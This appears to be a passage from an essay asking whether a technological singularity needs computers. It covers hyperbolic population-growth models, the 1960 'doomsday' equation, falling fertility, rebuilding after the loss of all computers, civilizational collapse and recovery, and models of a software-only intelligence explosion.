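On this view, brains and machines differ in degree. Both have a minimum generation time, but the machines' minimum may be far shorter. If it were three months, 49 generations would take about twelve years, compared with 1,225 years at the human pace of 25 years per generation. Biological intelligence would also miss most of the phase in which generations get shorter, because childhood leaves so little time to cut.

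A singularity in the strict sense, in which intelligence goes to infinity, could not happen if each round of improvement had to wait for a new generation of children, and it probably could not happen with digital minds either. Vinge's sense is the easiest to meet without digital minds, because it requires only one mind more intelligent than any present human. The loose sense, ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, could also be met if better researchers kept speeding up technology, though the pace of change could instead remain steady.

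The core sense is the hardest to judge. In his 2010 article, Chalmers defined it by Good's mechanism without requiring acceleration, so a chain of ever more intelligent generations would count even if it took a thousand years. But in his 2012 reply, he described a singularity as a "rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence". A human loop of 25-year generations could meet the earlier definition if the proportionality thesis held for long enough, but it would need far larger gains per generation than any existing method offers to meet the later one.

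## Accelerating growth before computers existed

Population growth sped up for most of history, even though each generation still took about 25 years to grow up. The world had perhaps 4 million people around 10,000 BC, and that number took more than 6,000 years to double. The population of three billion in 1960 doubled in under 40 years. Output and knowledge also grew at an increasing rate. Digital computers played no part in this until the 1940s, which suggests that the feedback loop behind a singularity does not need them.

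Robin Hanson made a similar point in the 1998 debate on the Extropians list. He took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking get faster. Hanson replied that progress had sped up greatly over the previous hundred thousand years while the processors, human brains, ran at the same speed. He added that progress hardly sped up in the twentieth century, when computers became much faster. Hal Finney, another member of the list, answered that many things affect the rate of progress and that computers might still be too small a share of the world's thinking to make a difference.

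Hanson's first observation shows that progress can accelerate without faster processors. An argument for a singularity without computers must also show that whatever sped up history could keep doing so, and that it would lead to more capable minds.

### The loop between people and ideas

The usual explanation for the acceleration is that population growth and invention reinforce each other. A larger population contains more people who might invent something, and an invention such as the plough helps everyone who hears about it, however many they are. Better tools produce more food, which keeps more children alive, and the larger next generation has more ideas.

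This differs from the growth of bacteria in a dish, which increase by the same percentage every hour while their food lasts. People can think, as Hart (2026) points out in *News just in*, so a larger human population can also improve its own conditions. Suppose that the yearly growth rate is proportional to the population, N:

dN/dt = cN²

The solution is a hyperbola:

N = 1 / (c(t₀ − t))

Here t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. If a population of one billion starts out growing at 0.5% a year, it reaches two billion after 100 years, four billion after 150 and eight billion after 175. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity after 200 years. A real population can't follow this singular growth all the way to t₀ because each generation takes a minimum time, but a hyperbola might still describe the population well until shortly before then.

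### Doomsday on a Friday

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve of this kind to world population. They suggested that crowding may speed up growth among creatures that can communicate, whereas biologists often assume that it slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. They reasoned that people form coalitions, and that in the limit all of humanity acts like one player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition may play better, so their model's growth rate rises with the population.

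They collected 24 population estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population. The formula reaches infinity in mid-November 2026, with an error of plus or minus five and a half years. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact date was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

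The paper predicted that technology, which had kept up with population for a hundred generations, would do so for at least three more. It therefore expected the great-great-grandchildren of people then living to "be squeezed to death" rather than starve.

The table compares their formula with the actual population in the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
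| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 |

The last actual figure is the United Nations projection given in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure, 8.2 billion. Even if t₀ is five and a half years later, to allow for the error range, and nothing else changes, the formula gives about 31 billion people for 2026, far above both figures.

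Even so, the formula did well for more than thirty years. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, says the formula began to go wrong around 1993. But by then the real growth rate had been falling for more than two decades. The curve didn't catch up until the 1990s because the population had started above it and grown faster in the 1960s than the formula implied.

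### A million years of population and output

Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) gave the loop a clearer economic basis. Kremer assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so technology's percentage growth rate is proportional to the population. Following Thomas Malthus, he also assumed that people have more surviving children whenever they have more than they need to subsist. Better technology then makes the population larger but leaves each person about as poor as before. Together, these assumptions imply that the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size.

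Kremer tested this on estimates going back to a million years BC. The line that fitted best was

growth rate (% a year) = −0.002 + 0.524 × population (in billions)

and it accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation in growth rates. As Ord notes, Kremer's full model produces hyperbolic growth in productivity as well as population.

A correlation like this could have other causes, so Kremer looked for something closer to an experiment. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If people produce ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster because they started with more people. By about 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population. The Americas came next, with cities and farming, then Australia, then Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died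 out. This order is the one the theory predicts, although five regions are a small sample, and they differed in their crops, animals and climates as well as their size.

David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, applied a similar idea to gross world product, the total value of everything people produce, from 10,000 BC to 2019. The expected growth rate in his model is

sYᴮ + δ

where Y is output and s, B and δ are constants that he estimated from the data. He also included random shocks, so that the model gives a range of possible futures. B came out at a little over a half, which means that a doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. The median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman didn't believe that output would become infinite. He took the result as a sign that the world economy may be unstable over the long run, and he pointed out that similar models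 can also collapse if they include the depletion of natural resources.

### Guesses about the ancient world

Most of the acceleration in these studies lies between periods without census data. The 1960 formula gives about 95 million people for the year AD 1, while more recent estimates run from 170 million to over 300 million. The average deviation of 7% therefore measures the curve's fit to the estimates available in 1960 more than its fit to the real population.

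Roodman's early data are not an independent check on Kremer's, because ancient output figures are mostly population estimates multiplied by a guess at income per person. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early figures are too unreliable to show that growth followed a smooth hyperbola.

Where the population estimates are detailed, they don't look very smooth. In the figures Kremer used, the population grew by about 0.12% a year between 1000 BC and AD 1, then by less than 0.03% a year until AD 600, even though the population was larger by then. Plagues and the collapse of empires may explain this, and a defender of the loop can treat them as temporary shocks. But shocks that last for centuries make it hard to tell a hyperbola from other curves. Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity at any date. Ord gives the example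 of a quantity A that grows at a rate of A × log(A), which is faster than any exponential but still finite at all times.

### A few jumps instead of a smooth curve

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) found that three periods of steady exponential growth fit estimates of world output over the last two million years well. Output doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting period, every 909 years in the farming period, and every 6.3 years in the industrial period. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold at the first transition and about 140-fold at the second. Another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to between nine and sixteen days. Hanson said the data only weakly suggest such a jump, since two transitions are very little evidence.

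Whether growth followed a curve or came in jumps matters for predicting a singularity. If a single loop has been speeding up growth for a million years, one might expect it to continue unless something stops it. If growth was steady apart from two jumps, each jump needs its own explanation, and so would a third. The end of the last ice age may have made farming practicable, while the Industrial Revolution may have depended on coal, trade or the habits of European science. Neither jump involved digital computers, which gives some support to the idea that a third could also come from an unexpected direction, but no reason to expect it at any particular time. Hanson has mostly pointed to machine intelligence when discussing what might cause another jump.

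### Smaller families

The loop stopped accelerating population growth in the second half of the twentieth century. World population grew by just over 2% a year in the 1960s. StatisticsTimes puts the rate for 2026 at 0.83%, whereas Kremer's line would give 4.3% for a population of 8.3 billion.

The link between more food and more people broke. Malthus's assumption held when most people were poor, but as countries grew richer, parents chose to have fewer children. The Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy?* says that the global average fell from more than five births per woman in the 1960s to about 2.25 in 2023. A population needs about 2.1 to stay the same size in the long run. Kremer allowed for this change in his model, in which population growth falls once incomes are high enough.

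Cohen says that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, which ends by calling for population control. Von Foerster and colleagues wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady by cutting the average family to slightly more than two children. Families are now about that size, mostly without the heavy taxes on larger ones that the paper mentions, though China used coercion. Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that it was tongue-in-cheek and meant to show how hopeless it is to extrapolate from a fixed model when people can change their behaviour.

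Forecasters disagree about when the world's population will start to fall. The United Nations (2024) expects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and the U.S. Census Bureau expects 10.6 billion in 2092. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put the peak at 2056 and conclude that births have probably already dropped below the replacement level, according to Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026). Projections for 2050 in the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) range from 8.9 billion to more than 10 billion.

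A shrinking population could cause technology to level off, not just stop its growth from accelerating. In Jones's equation from the previous section, the rate of progress depends on the number of researchers, and each new idea is harder to find than the last. If the number of researchers falls by a fixed percentage every year, the total amount of future research is finite, and technology levels off. Charles Jones (2022) worked out this possibility in *The End of Economic Growth?*. Countries can delay this outcome for a long time by educating more people and moving more of them into research, but neither can go on forever.

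Large families would not have kept the acceleration going for much longer either. If every couple had eight surviving children and each generation took 25 years, the population would quadruple every generation, growing 5% to 6% a year. The growth rate in the 1960 formula exceeds that after about 2009, when the formula gives a population of ten billion.

### Money into researchers

*1960* (Alexander, 2019) is the best-known account of how the loop might start again. The essayist Scott Alexander argues that the singularity in von Foerster's equations was cancelled when population growth slowed in the 1960s and richer societies could no longer turn their wealth into more people, and so into more researchers. Industrial machines made up for some of the loss by letting each worker produce more, but they did not come up with ideas. AI might, and then a society could turn money directly into researchers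 by building more computers. In the SSC Podcast version (2019), Alexander calls the essay very speculative and credits most of its good ideas to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

AI workers would repair the broken link in the loop, because the number of copies of a program does not depend on how many children people want. Growth could then become explosive again, as the previous section described.

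However, this reply makes the loop depend on computers, but the historical loop was supposed to show that they are unnecessary. Wealth could produce more research without computers if governments paid people to have more children, or if parents used the biological methods described earlier to have more capable ones. But each new researcher would still take about 25 years to raise, and no society has yet found a subsidy that restores the birth rates of the 1960s. If programs cannot think, past acceleration is therefore weak evidence about the future.

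Ord objects that models in which AI only gets cheaper to run describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of workers grows but their intelligence stays the same, rather than an intelligence explosion. The historical loop between people and ideas also produced more minds, but not the better minds that Good's mechanism requires. On Kremer's figures, there were about a thousand times as many people in 1990 as in 5000 BC, but there is no sign that they were born with better brains.

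### Firms, markets and science as superhuman minds

Damien Sullivan argued in the 1998 discussion that the better minds are already here, because people working together form them. He wrote that no single person can fully understand a Boeing 747, yet a company can design and build one. The chief executive is only human, but makes decisions that depend on far more thinking than one person could do. Sullivan credited language, writing, money and law, which let strangers cooperate in large, long-lasting organizations that can also change themselves. He concluded that, as far as superhuman beings and their achievements are concerned, "the Singularity happened already", or people are living through it.

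If he was right, a singularity does not need digital computers, since all four of those inventions are much older. Vinge took the idea seriously. He recalled that someone in the audience at a 1982 AI conference said this kind of singularity happened centuries ago. He also listed "Metaman", the idea that humanity and its machines form one global organism, among the less likely ways a singularity might still come. He expected a singularity of that kind to be gentle.

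In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2021) doubts that one mind could make itself much more intelligent, but he thinks that civilization as a whole improves itself. People born ten thousand years ago were probably as intelligent as people are now. Their descendants can do more because they inherit better tools for thinking and use them to invent others. A schoolchild who learns long division with modern numerals can do calculations that would have been laborious for a Roman engineer.

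Whether an organization counts as a superhuman mind depends on the task. By Chalmers's behavioural standard, an aircraft company is better than any individual at designing airliners. It can divide the work among many people, who can check one another's results. It has much less advantage when a problem requires one difficult idea, because somebody still has to think of it. Ten thousand competent mathematicians can try more approaches than one great mathematician and still miss the one that works. Organizations are also slow, and their members spend much of their time keeping one another informed.

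Even if organizations do count, a singularity in the core sense also requires them to create more capable successors, and to keep doing so until the successors are far beyond the starting level. Civilization has done something like this over ten thousand years, but its recent record, including the falling productivity of chip and drug research, does not look like a runaway. Sullivan himself described how people had extended their minds first with paper and then with computers, and saw no reason why the next step should bring explosive growth instead of ordinary exponential growth.

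The growth of civilization fits the loose sense of "singularity", ever-faster change with unpredictable consequences, at least until the middle of the twentieth century. It fits Vinge's sense only if a company counts as an intelligence greater than a human one. Neither fit would settle whether a singularity needs computers, because people who say it does are talking about individual minds that can think what no human can. They don't deny that farming, printing or the joint-stock company was possible without computers.

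Michael Lorrey, another participant in 1998, suggested that the singularity is a horizon that always lies ahead, because people who reach a more advanced stage can also see further. A modern city might already be beyond the horizon of someone from a much simpler society. Vinge agreed that it might look that way to a person who became superhuman, but he kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as great as that from a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, to a human. Unlike a goldfish, a visitor from 5000 BC could learn to live in a modern city, and the visitor's children could become engineers there.

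## If existing computers were destroyed

Suppose that one catastrophe destroys every digital computer, as the first section imagined, and that people are free to make new ones. The simplest reason to think a singularity could still happen is that computers would come back:

1. The knowledge of how to make computers survives in engineers' heads and in books.
2. People still want computers, for the same reasons as before.
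3. People can still get or replace the materials, energy and equipment they need to make them.
4. So people will make computers again and improve them until they match the ones they lost.
5. If the lost computers would have led to a singularity, the new ones will too, unless something permanent happens first.

According to this rebuilding argument, destroying existing computers would only delay a singularity, because people would soon build new ones. The argument therefore doesn't support the idea that a singularity can happen without computers.

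The second premise looks the safest. Governments paid for the first electronic computers because they wanted to break codes and calculate the paths of shells, and they would still want to do both. Whether the other premises hold depends on what the catastrophe destroys and how many people survive.

### What would have to be lost

Computers are so widespread that hardly anything could destroy them all. Billions of people carry one, and each year manufacturers sell tens of billions of microcontrollers, the tiny computers inside cars, pumps and washing machines. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, described a scenario, "The Machines Stop", in which all computers fail. He doubted that bad software could cause this, as long as the world runs many different kinds. He worried more about semiconductors, because nearly everything now depends on them and certain parts are the same everywhere.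 An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth could damage electronics over a wide area, but Vinge thought the danger went beyond this obvious threat.

Trained AI models are less widely spread. Thousands of people have copies of the models that developers release for download, but the strongest private models are probably stored in a small number of data centres. Nobody keeps trained models on paper. A model with 10¹² parameters, printed at 5,000 numbers a page, would fill 400,000 books of 500 pages each.

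Hundreds of factories in Asia, Europe and America make older kinds of chip, but very few make the most advanced ones. In *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association reported that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors of 2019, and South Korea had the rest. Taiwan's largest chip-maker, TSMC, has since started production in Arizona, so Taiwan's share is probably a little lower now.

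Production of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light, is even more concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which the most advanced chips require. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts. A laser produces the light by hitting droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, and a single German firm makes the mirrors. Engineers took more than thirty years to get from the first experiments with this light to commercial chips.

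A much smaller catastrophe than the loss of all computers could therefore stop production of the best chips. People would still have billions of computers and could use them to design replacement factories. The 2021 report estimated that if Taiwan's chip plants closed for good, other countries would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace them. That estimate assumes that computers everywhere else still work and that suppliers can still deliver.

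### Starting again with simpler machines

If every computer were destroyed, chip-makers could not use modern plants to replace them, because those plants need computers to run. But people built the first computers without existing ones to help. ENIAC, which American engineers finished in 1945, used about 18,000 vacuum tubes and no chips. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and its designers drew the layout by hand. Some university laboratories still have lithography equipment that a person can align through a microscope. Rebuilders could make simple processors with tools like these, use them to control better equipment, and repeat the process to make more advanced chips.

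People might build the first new computers within weeks. Hobbyists have made working processors from individual transistors, and warehouses are full of them, although a pulse that destroyed every computer might ruin those too. The glass plates that carry the patterns of existing chips would survive, so a factory that regained control of its machines could print an old design even if the design files were lost.

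But a few simple computers would do little to bring a singularity closer. A large AI training run takes about 10²⁶ operations. At full speed, the Cray-1 supercomputer of 1976 would need 20 billion years to perform that many. The fastest machine of 2008 would need about 3,000 years, and the fastest of 2022 about three. Better algorithms would reduce these times, but unless the reduction were enormous, the rebuilders would have to regain most of the progress in chips since the 1970s before they could train anything like today's models.

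The first time, people took about eighty years to get from ENIAC to the AI models of the 2020s. Knowing which inventions worked should save the rebuilders decades of research, but they would also have to earn a living in a world that had just lost its banks, telephones and logistics. If society holds together, a delay of ten to eighty years seems reasonable, but this is a guess from history, and the lower end requires most factory equipment to be usable.

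### Skills that nobody has written down

Books and engineers may preserve less than the first premise suggests. Under a policy called Copy Exactly, Intel long built new factories by copying a working plant down to details that looked irrelevant, because its engineers could not always tell which details mattered. In 2023 TSMC postponed the opening of its first Arizona plant because it could not find enough skilled workers there, and sent technicians from Taiwan to help. The Arizona staff had access to TSMC's documents but still needed that help.

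A rich country can lose such a skill in peacetime. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, around 1989. When it wanted more after 2000, it had few records and few experienced staff. Engineers followed the old process and got a worse product. They eventually found that modern cleaning of the ingredients removed an impurity that the original makers had never known was essential.

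Some of the skill needed to run the most advanced plants is unwritten, so it would be lost if they stayed idle too long. The engineers are alive in this scenario and could teach others, but only if they had something to practise on. After forty idle years, almost everyone who had run one of these plants would be retired or dead, and the next generation would have to work out the missing details by trial and error, as the original engineers did.

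Chip-making also needs many suppliers with rare skills. At more than fifty points in the supply chain, one region holds over 65% of the world market, according to the 2021 report. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a popular guide to rebuilding civilization, told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, that the hardest mistake to avoid was assuming that cheap things are easy to make. A product can be cheap because a huge industry makes it. His best example is silicon, which comes from sand. Sand is everywhere, but purifying silicon enough for a microchip, or even a solar panel, is so hard that he doubts a recovering society could do it early on.

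### When the machines take everything else with them

Many people would probably die if existing computers were destroyed, although philosophers can stipulate that only the computers disappear. Microcontrollers run water pumps, power stations, lorries and hospital equipment, and cities have food for only a few days. Vinge called cheap embedded computing an economic miracle that "puts us way out on a limb". He recommended encouraging hobbyists who work without semiconductors, because he thought they might save civilization, though not a large number of lives.

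Luisa Rodriguez, who studied civilizational collapse for the Forethought Foundation, defines it as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial food, water and power, for more than six months. Losing every computer could plausibly cause such a collapse. She did not study that case, but she considered three catastrophes that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people, with increasing damage to infrastructure and climate. She judged the first exceedingly unlikely to lead directly to human extinction, the second very unlikely and the third fairly unlikely. Even if half of humanity died and all critical systems failed, she expected tens of millions of people to survive indefinitely by farming, hunting and gathering.

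She thought leftover food and supplies would keep people alive while they learned these skills. She was also optimistic because survivors would live in many separate groups, which are unlikely all to fail. Suppose that eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With eight groups of a million, each facing the same odds, it is 92%. Both calculations assume that the groups' fates are independent. A long volcanic winter or a new disease could hit every group at once, which would bring the chance of extinction for 800 groups closer to the figure for eight.

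Survivors would still be far from able to make microchips. In a later draft, Rodriguez guessed that people who had fallen back to hunting and gathering would take 100 to 3,700 years to return to an industrial society in her best case, and 1,000 to 33,000 years in her pessimistic case. She warned when she published the draft that parts of it were probably wrong, and said she had come to think permanent stagnation somewhat more likely.

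The estimates take the time industrialization might need if history ran again and divide it by 3 to 90 to account for survivors' advantages. Books contribute a factor of at most 2, and faster population growth at most 3. Most of the rest comes from a factor of 5 to 10, which Rodriguez calls very speculative, for surviving institutions and values such as respect for scientific method. Without that factor, recovery might be nine times faster than the first time or only half as fast. The starting figure is also uncertain. Farming began independently in several places, but the Industrial Revolution happened only once, which makes it hard to estimate how often such events occur.

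Other writers are also fairly optimistic about recovery. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill put the chance of an eventual industrial recovery at around 90% or more. In a comment on Happier World's video *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, which summarizes the book's chapter on the subject, the researcher Haydn Belfield says he reached a similar conclusion in his own work, that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely. These are informed guesses, since nobody has seen an industrial civilization collapse worldwide.

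### Whether there would be enough fuel

The most common objection to this optimism is that people have already used the most accessible resources. *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this to an apple tree whose low fruit is gone, so that reaching the same level of technology a second time is harder than the first.

Metals are a weak example of this because most of what people have mined is still in buildings and machines. Dartnell says that survivors could smelt even a badly rusted skyscraper as very rich ore. Fossil fuels are different because burning uses them up. In a 2015 essay quoted in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, Dartnell noted that mirrors can concentrate sunlight to make steam, but that a blast furnace needs temperatures that are hard to reach without burning something.

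He told 80,000 Hours that oil would be difficult to get but that plenty of coal remains near the surface in places such as China and Russia. Charcoal could replace some of it, as it does in part of Brazil's steel industry. If most people had died, forests would spread over abandoned farmland within a decade or two and provide the wood. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord grants that resources tend to get harder to reach as people use them up, but points out that survivors would also find resources in mines already being worked, in storage and in ruins.

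MacAskill roughly estimated the chance of recovery at 95% with accessible coal and 90% without it, so he thought the lack of coal would double the chance of failure. The objection will become stronger if people keep burning coal for another century or two. It has little force if the catastrophe destroys only computers, because miners would still have their mines and would mainly need to learn to work them without automatic controls.

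### What Vinge and Sandberg expected

In the 1998 debate on Vinge's essay, the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg argued that civilizations have risen and fallen for millennia without losing much useful knowledge. Greek engineers, for example, could do what Egyptian engineers had done, and more. A global disaster might destroy technologies that rely on a complex world economy, but Sandberg expected the loss to be temporary unless the disaster profoundly changed how societies work. Vinge agreed at the time that even large-scale destruction would probably have little effect on technical progress. He thought one of the few exceptions was a race between two states to build a superhuman mind for their armies.

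Sandberg's historical evidence is weaker than it looks, because when Rome fell, people in Constantinople, Persia and China kept their own engineers and libraries, and Europeans could later learn from them. A disaster that struck everywhere would leave no such neighbours. Roman concrete is a partial exception to his rule, since western Europeans went without anything comparable for centuries despite living among its ruins. Sandberg warned in a 1996 mailing-list message that many grand visions of the future assume continued economic and technological growth, which nobody can be sure of.

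Vinge's later remarks are more mixed. In 1999 he told Prometheus, the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, that people could come back from a crash "quite fast" as long as they were not extinct. One reason, which he gave in a Gizmodo interview about his fiction, is that people who know what is possible can skip whole stages of technological history. A society with the right books could go from sailing ships to radio without going through every stage in between.

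By 2007 Vinge had become less sure. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), he asked how fast humanity could recover from a major catastrophe and whether it could recover fully. He described a future called "The Wheel of Time", in which disasters and recoveries follow one another for thousands of years, and admitted that "we know almost nothing about such cycles". He still considered the singularity the most likely outcome if no catastrophe occurred.

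Repeated disasters would undermine the rebuilding argument even if people recovered from each one. Suppose that rebuilding takes 100 years without interruption, and that each year there is a 1% chance of another catastrophe that destroys everything rebuilt. Rebuilding would then take 173 years on average. If it took only 30 years without interruption, the average would be 35. Disasters delay a slower recovery far more because they are more likely to strike before it is finished.

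### What a delay costs

The last step of the argument allows for something permanent to happen before computers return. That could be human extinction, or what *Irrecoverable collapse*, another contribution to the Effective Altruism Forum, describes as a fall from which population, science and industry never climb back. If the chance of permanent ruin is p each year and the delay lasts T years, the chance of getting through the delay is

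(1 − p)ᵀ

With a delay of 100 years and a risk of 0.2% a year, this is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. The table gives the result for other delays and risks.

| Delay | Risk of 0.05% a year | Risk of 0.2% a year | Risk of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
| 30 years | 98.5% | 94% | 74% |
| 100 years | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 300 years | 86% | 55% | 5% |
| 1,000 years | 61% | 14% | 0.004% |

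These percentages multiply whatever chance a singularity had before the catastrophe. If that chance was 50%, a delay of 100 years with a yearly risk of 0.2% reduces it to 41%. Losing only the machines, and so a few decades, makes only a modest difference unless the yearly risk is high. A collapse that takes a thousand years to reverse could make a singularity unlikely even if people were always going to rebuild.

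The risk of 0.2% is only an example, but it is close to a published estimate. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at one in six over the next hundred years, or about 0.18% a year if spread evenly. The largest part of that, a one in ten chance, came from AI that people fail to control, which could not run without computers. His other estimates come to roughly 9% a century, which would raise the chance of getting through a 100-year delay to 91%. However, a poor and divided world recovering from a disaster may be in more danger than the one Ord considered.

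The risk does not have to be constant. If it were 1% a year for the first ten years and 0.1% for the next ninety, the chance of getting through would be 83%, almost the same as before. Uncertainty about the risk matters more when the delay is long. If the true figure is equally likely to be zero or 0.4% a year, the average is still 0.2%, but the chance of getting through a thousand years is 51% instead of 14%, because there is a 50% chance that there is no risk.

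### Erewhon and Dune

In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a remote country where the authorities take away his watch. The country once had better machinery than Victorian England. About four hundred years earlier, a professor there had argued that machines were evolving and would eventually supplant humanity. After a civil war that killed half the population, the winners destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years and made further invention illegal.

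The Erewhonians later regained some of the knowledge. Long after the war, their scholars collected fragments of the old machines and wrote treatises on what each had done, but they studied them as English antiquarians study flint arrowheads. They could have recovered the machines, but no sane person wanted to use them again, so Butler's story keeps most of the rebuilding argument's first premise and removes the second.

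In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), people destroyed computers and thinking machines in a long holy war that ended more than ten thousand years before the story begins. A religious commandment still forbids anyone to make a machine in the likeness of a human mind. People still need the work that computers did, so they train "mentats" to calculate and analyse, and other groups improve their minds with drugs and selective breeding. Because this need survived, people would have rebuilt the machines if the commandment had not forbidden it.

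If people still want computers after the existing ones are destroyed, somebody has to keep preventing their return. A single act of destruction might be enough if everyone stopped wanting them. Rodriguez makes this point about survivors who blame technology for a collapse, saying that their aversion would have to spread to every group on Earth and last. Erewhon could manage without machines partly because mountains cut it off from the rest of the world, including England, where engineers were still building better ones.

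## If technological progress stopped

If technological progress stopped, existing computers and laboratories would keep working. Whether a singularity could still happen would depend on what had stopped. If chips stopped improving, programmers could still write better software, and if AI were banned, geneticists could try to raise human intelligence.

### Better software on the same chips

Chip-makers might reach a physical limit, or a new factory might cost more than anyone would pay, but people would still have the chips they already own. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading companies now employ. The estimate assumes programs that match experts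 at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's.

Such a workforce could try to improve itself through software alone. Jones's equation, which relates progress to the number of researchers and the difficulty of finding new ideas, shows when this would lead to a runaway. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful work a program gets out of a given chip, and let C be total computing power, which stays fixed. The number of AI researchers is then C × A, because halving the computing that a program needs allows twice as many copies to run. As Ord shows, substituting this into the equation gives

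rate of progress = c × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent of A determines whether growth keeps accelerating or slows. Suppose λ is 0.6, so that doubling the number of researchers raises their output by about half. If β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency raises the percentage growth rate by 15%. If β is 0.8, the exponent is 0.8, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by 13%.

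The table shows how many times efficiency would multiply if it started out growing at a rate of 2.7 times a year.

| Years | β = 0.4 (exponent 1.2) | β = 0.6 (exponent 1) | β = 0.8 (exponent 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 13 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 98 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 55 | 19 |
| 5 | infinite | 148 | 32 |

The starting rate is realistic. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, which imply that the computing needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, so efficiency grows by a factor of 2.8 to 4 each year. No real process could reach infinity, because each round of improvement takes some minimum time, but the formula passes a thousandfold gain in under four years.

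The model also assumes that software can always get better. In 1998 Vinge imagined a "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, so fixed hardware would limit how good software could get. Vinge did not claim that this was true. He would bet on the limit if programmers kept trying to specify everything a large system does, and on the singularity if they turned to less predictable, more biological methods. Developers now train neural networks instead of writing their behaviour line by line, which is closer to the biological approach.

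C might not stay fixed either. If factories kept running, they could make more chips of the existing design, and the workforce would grow faster than in the table. If they closed, nobody would replace the chips that wore out. With β at 0.4, if half the chips failed every five years, the formula would reach infinity after about six and a half years instead of five. If half failed every year, efficiency would level off at about 26 times its starting level. So a runaway on old hardware would have to start before too much of the hardware had failed.

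### Whether research needs more computing power

Growth speeds up if the ratio λ/β, often called the returns to research effort, is above 1. In the table, the ratio is 1.5 for the runaway and 0.75 for the slowdown. Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. They calculate that AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half if the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else limited progress.

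These estimates come from limited data, and past returns may not last. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that researchers can find each idea only once and have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

The simple model leaves out researchers' need for computers to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a number, σ, to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power. If σ is above 1, an explosion through software alone looks at least possible. If σ is below 1, one would require ideas to become *easier* to find as software improves, and if they did, a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion too.

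For example, suppose labour and computing power contribute equally at the start and σ is 0.5. Even an infinite number of researchers would then only double total research effort, because they would all be waiting for the same machines.

Nobody knows σ well. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it may be possible if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but other results may appear only at full scale.

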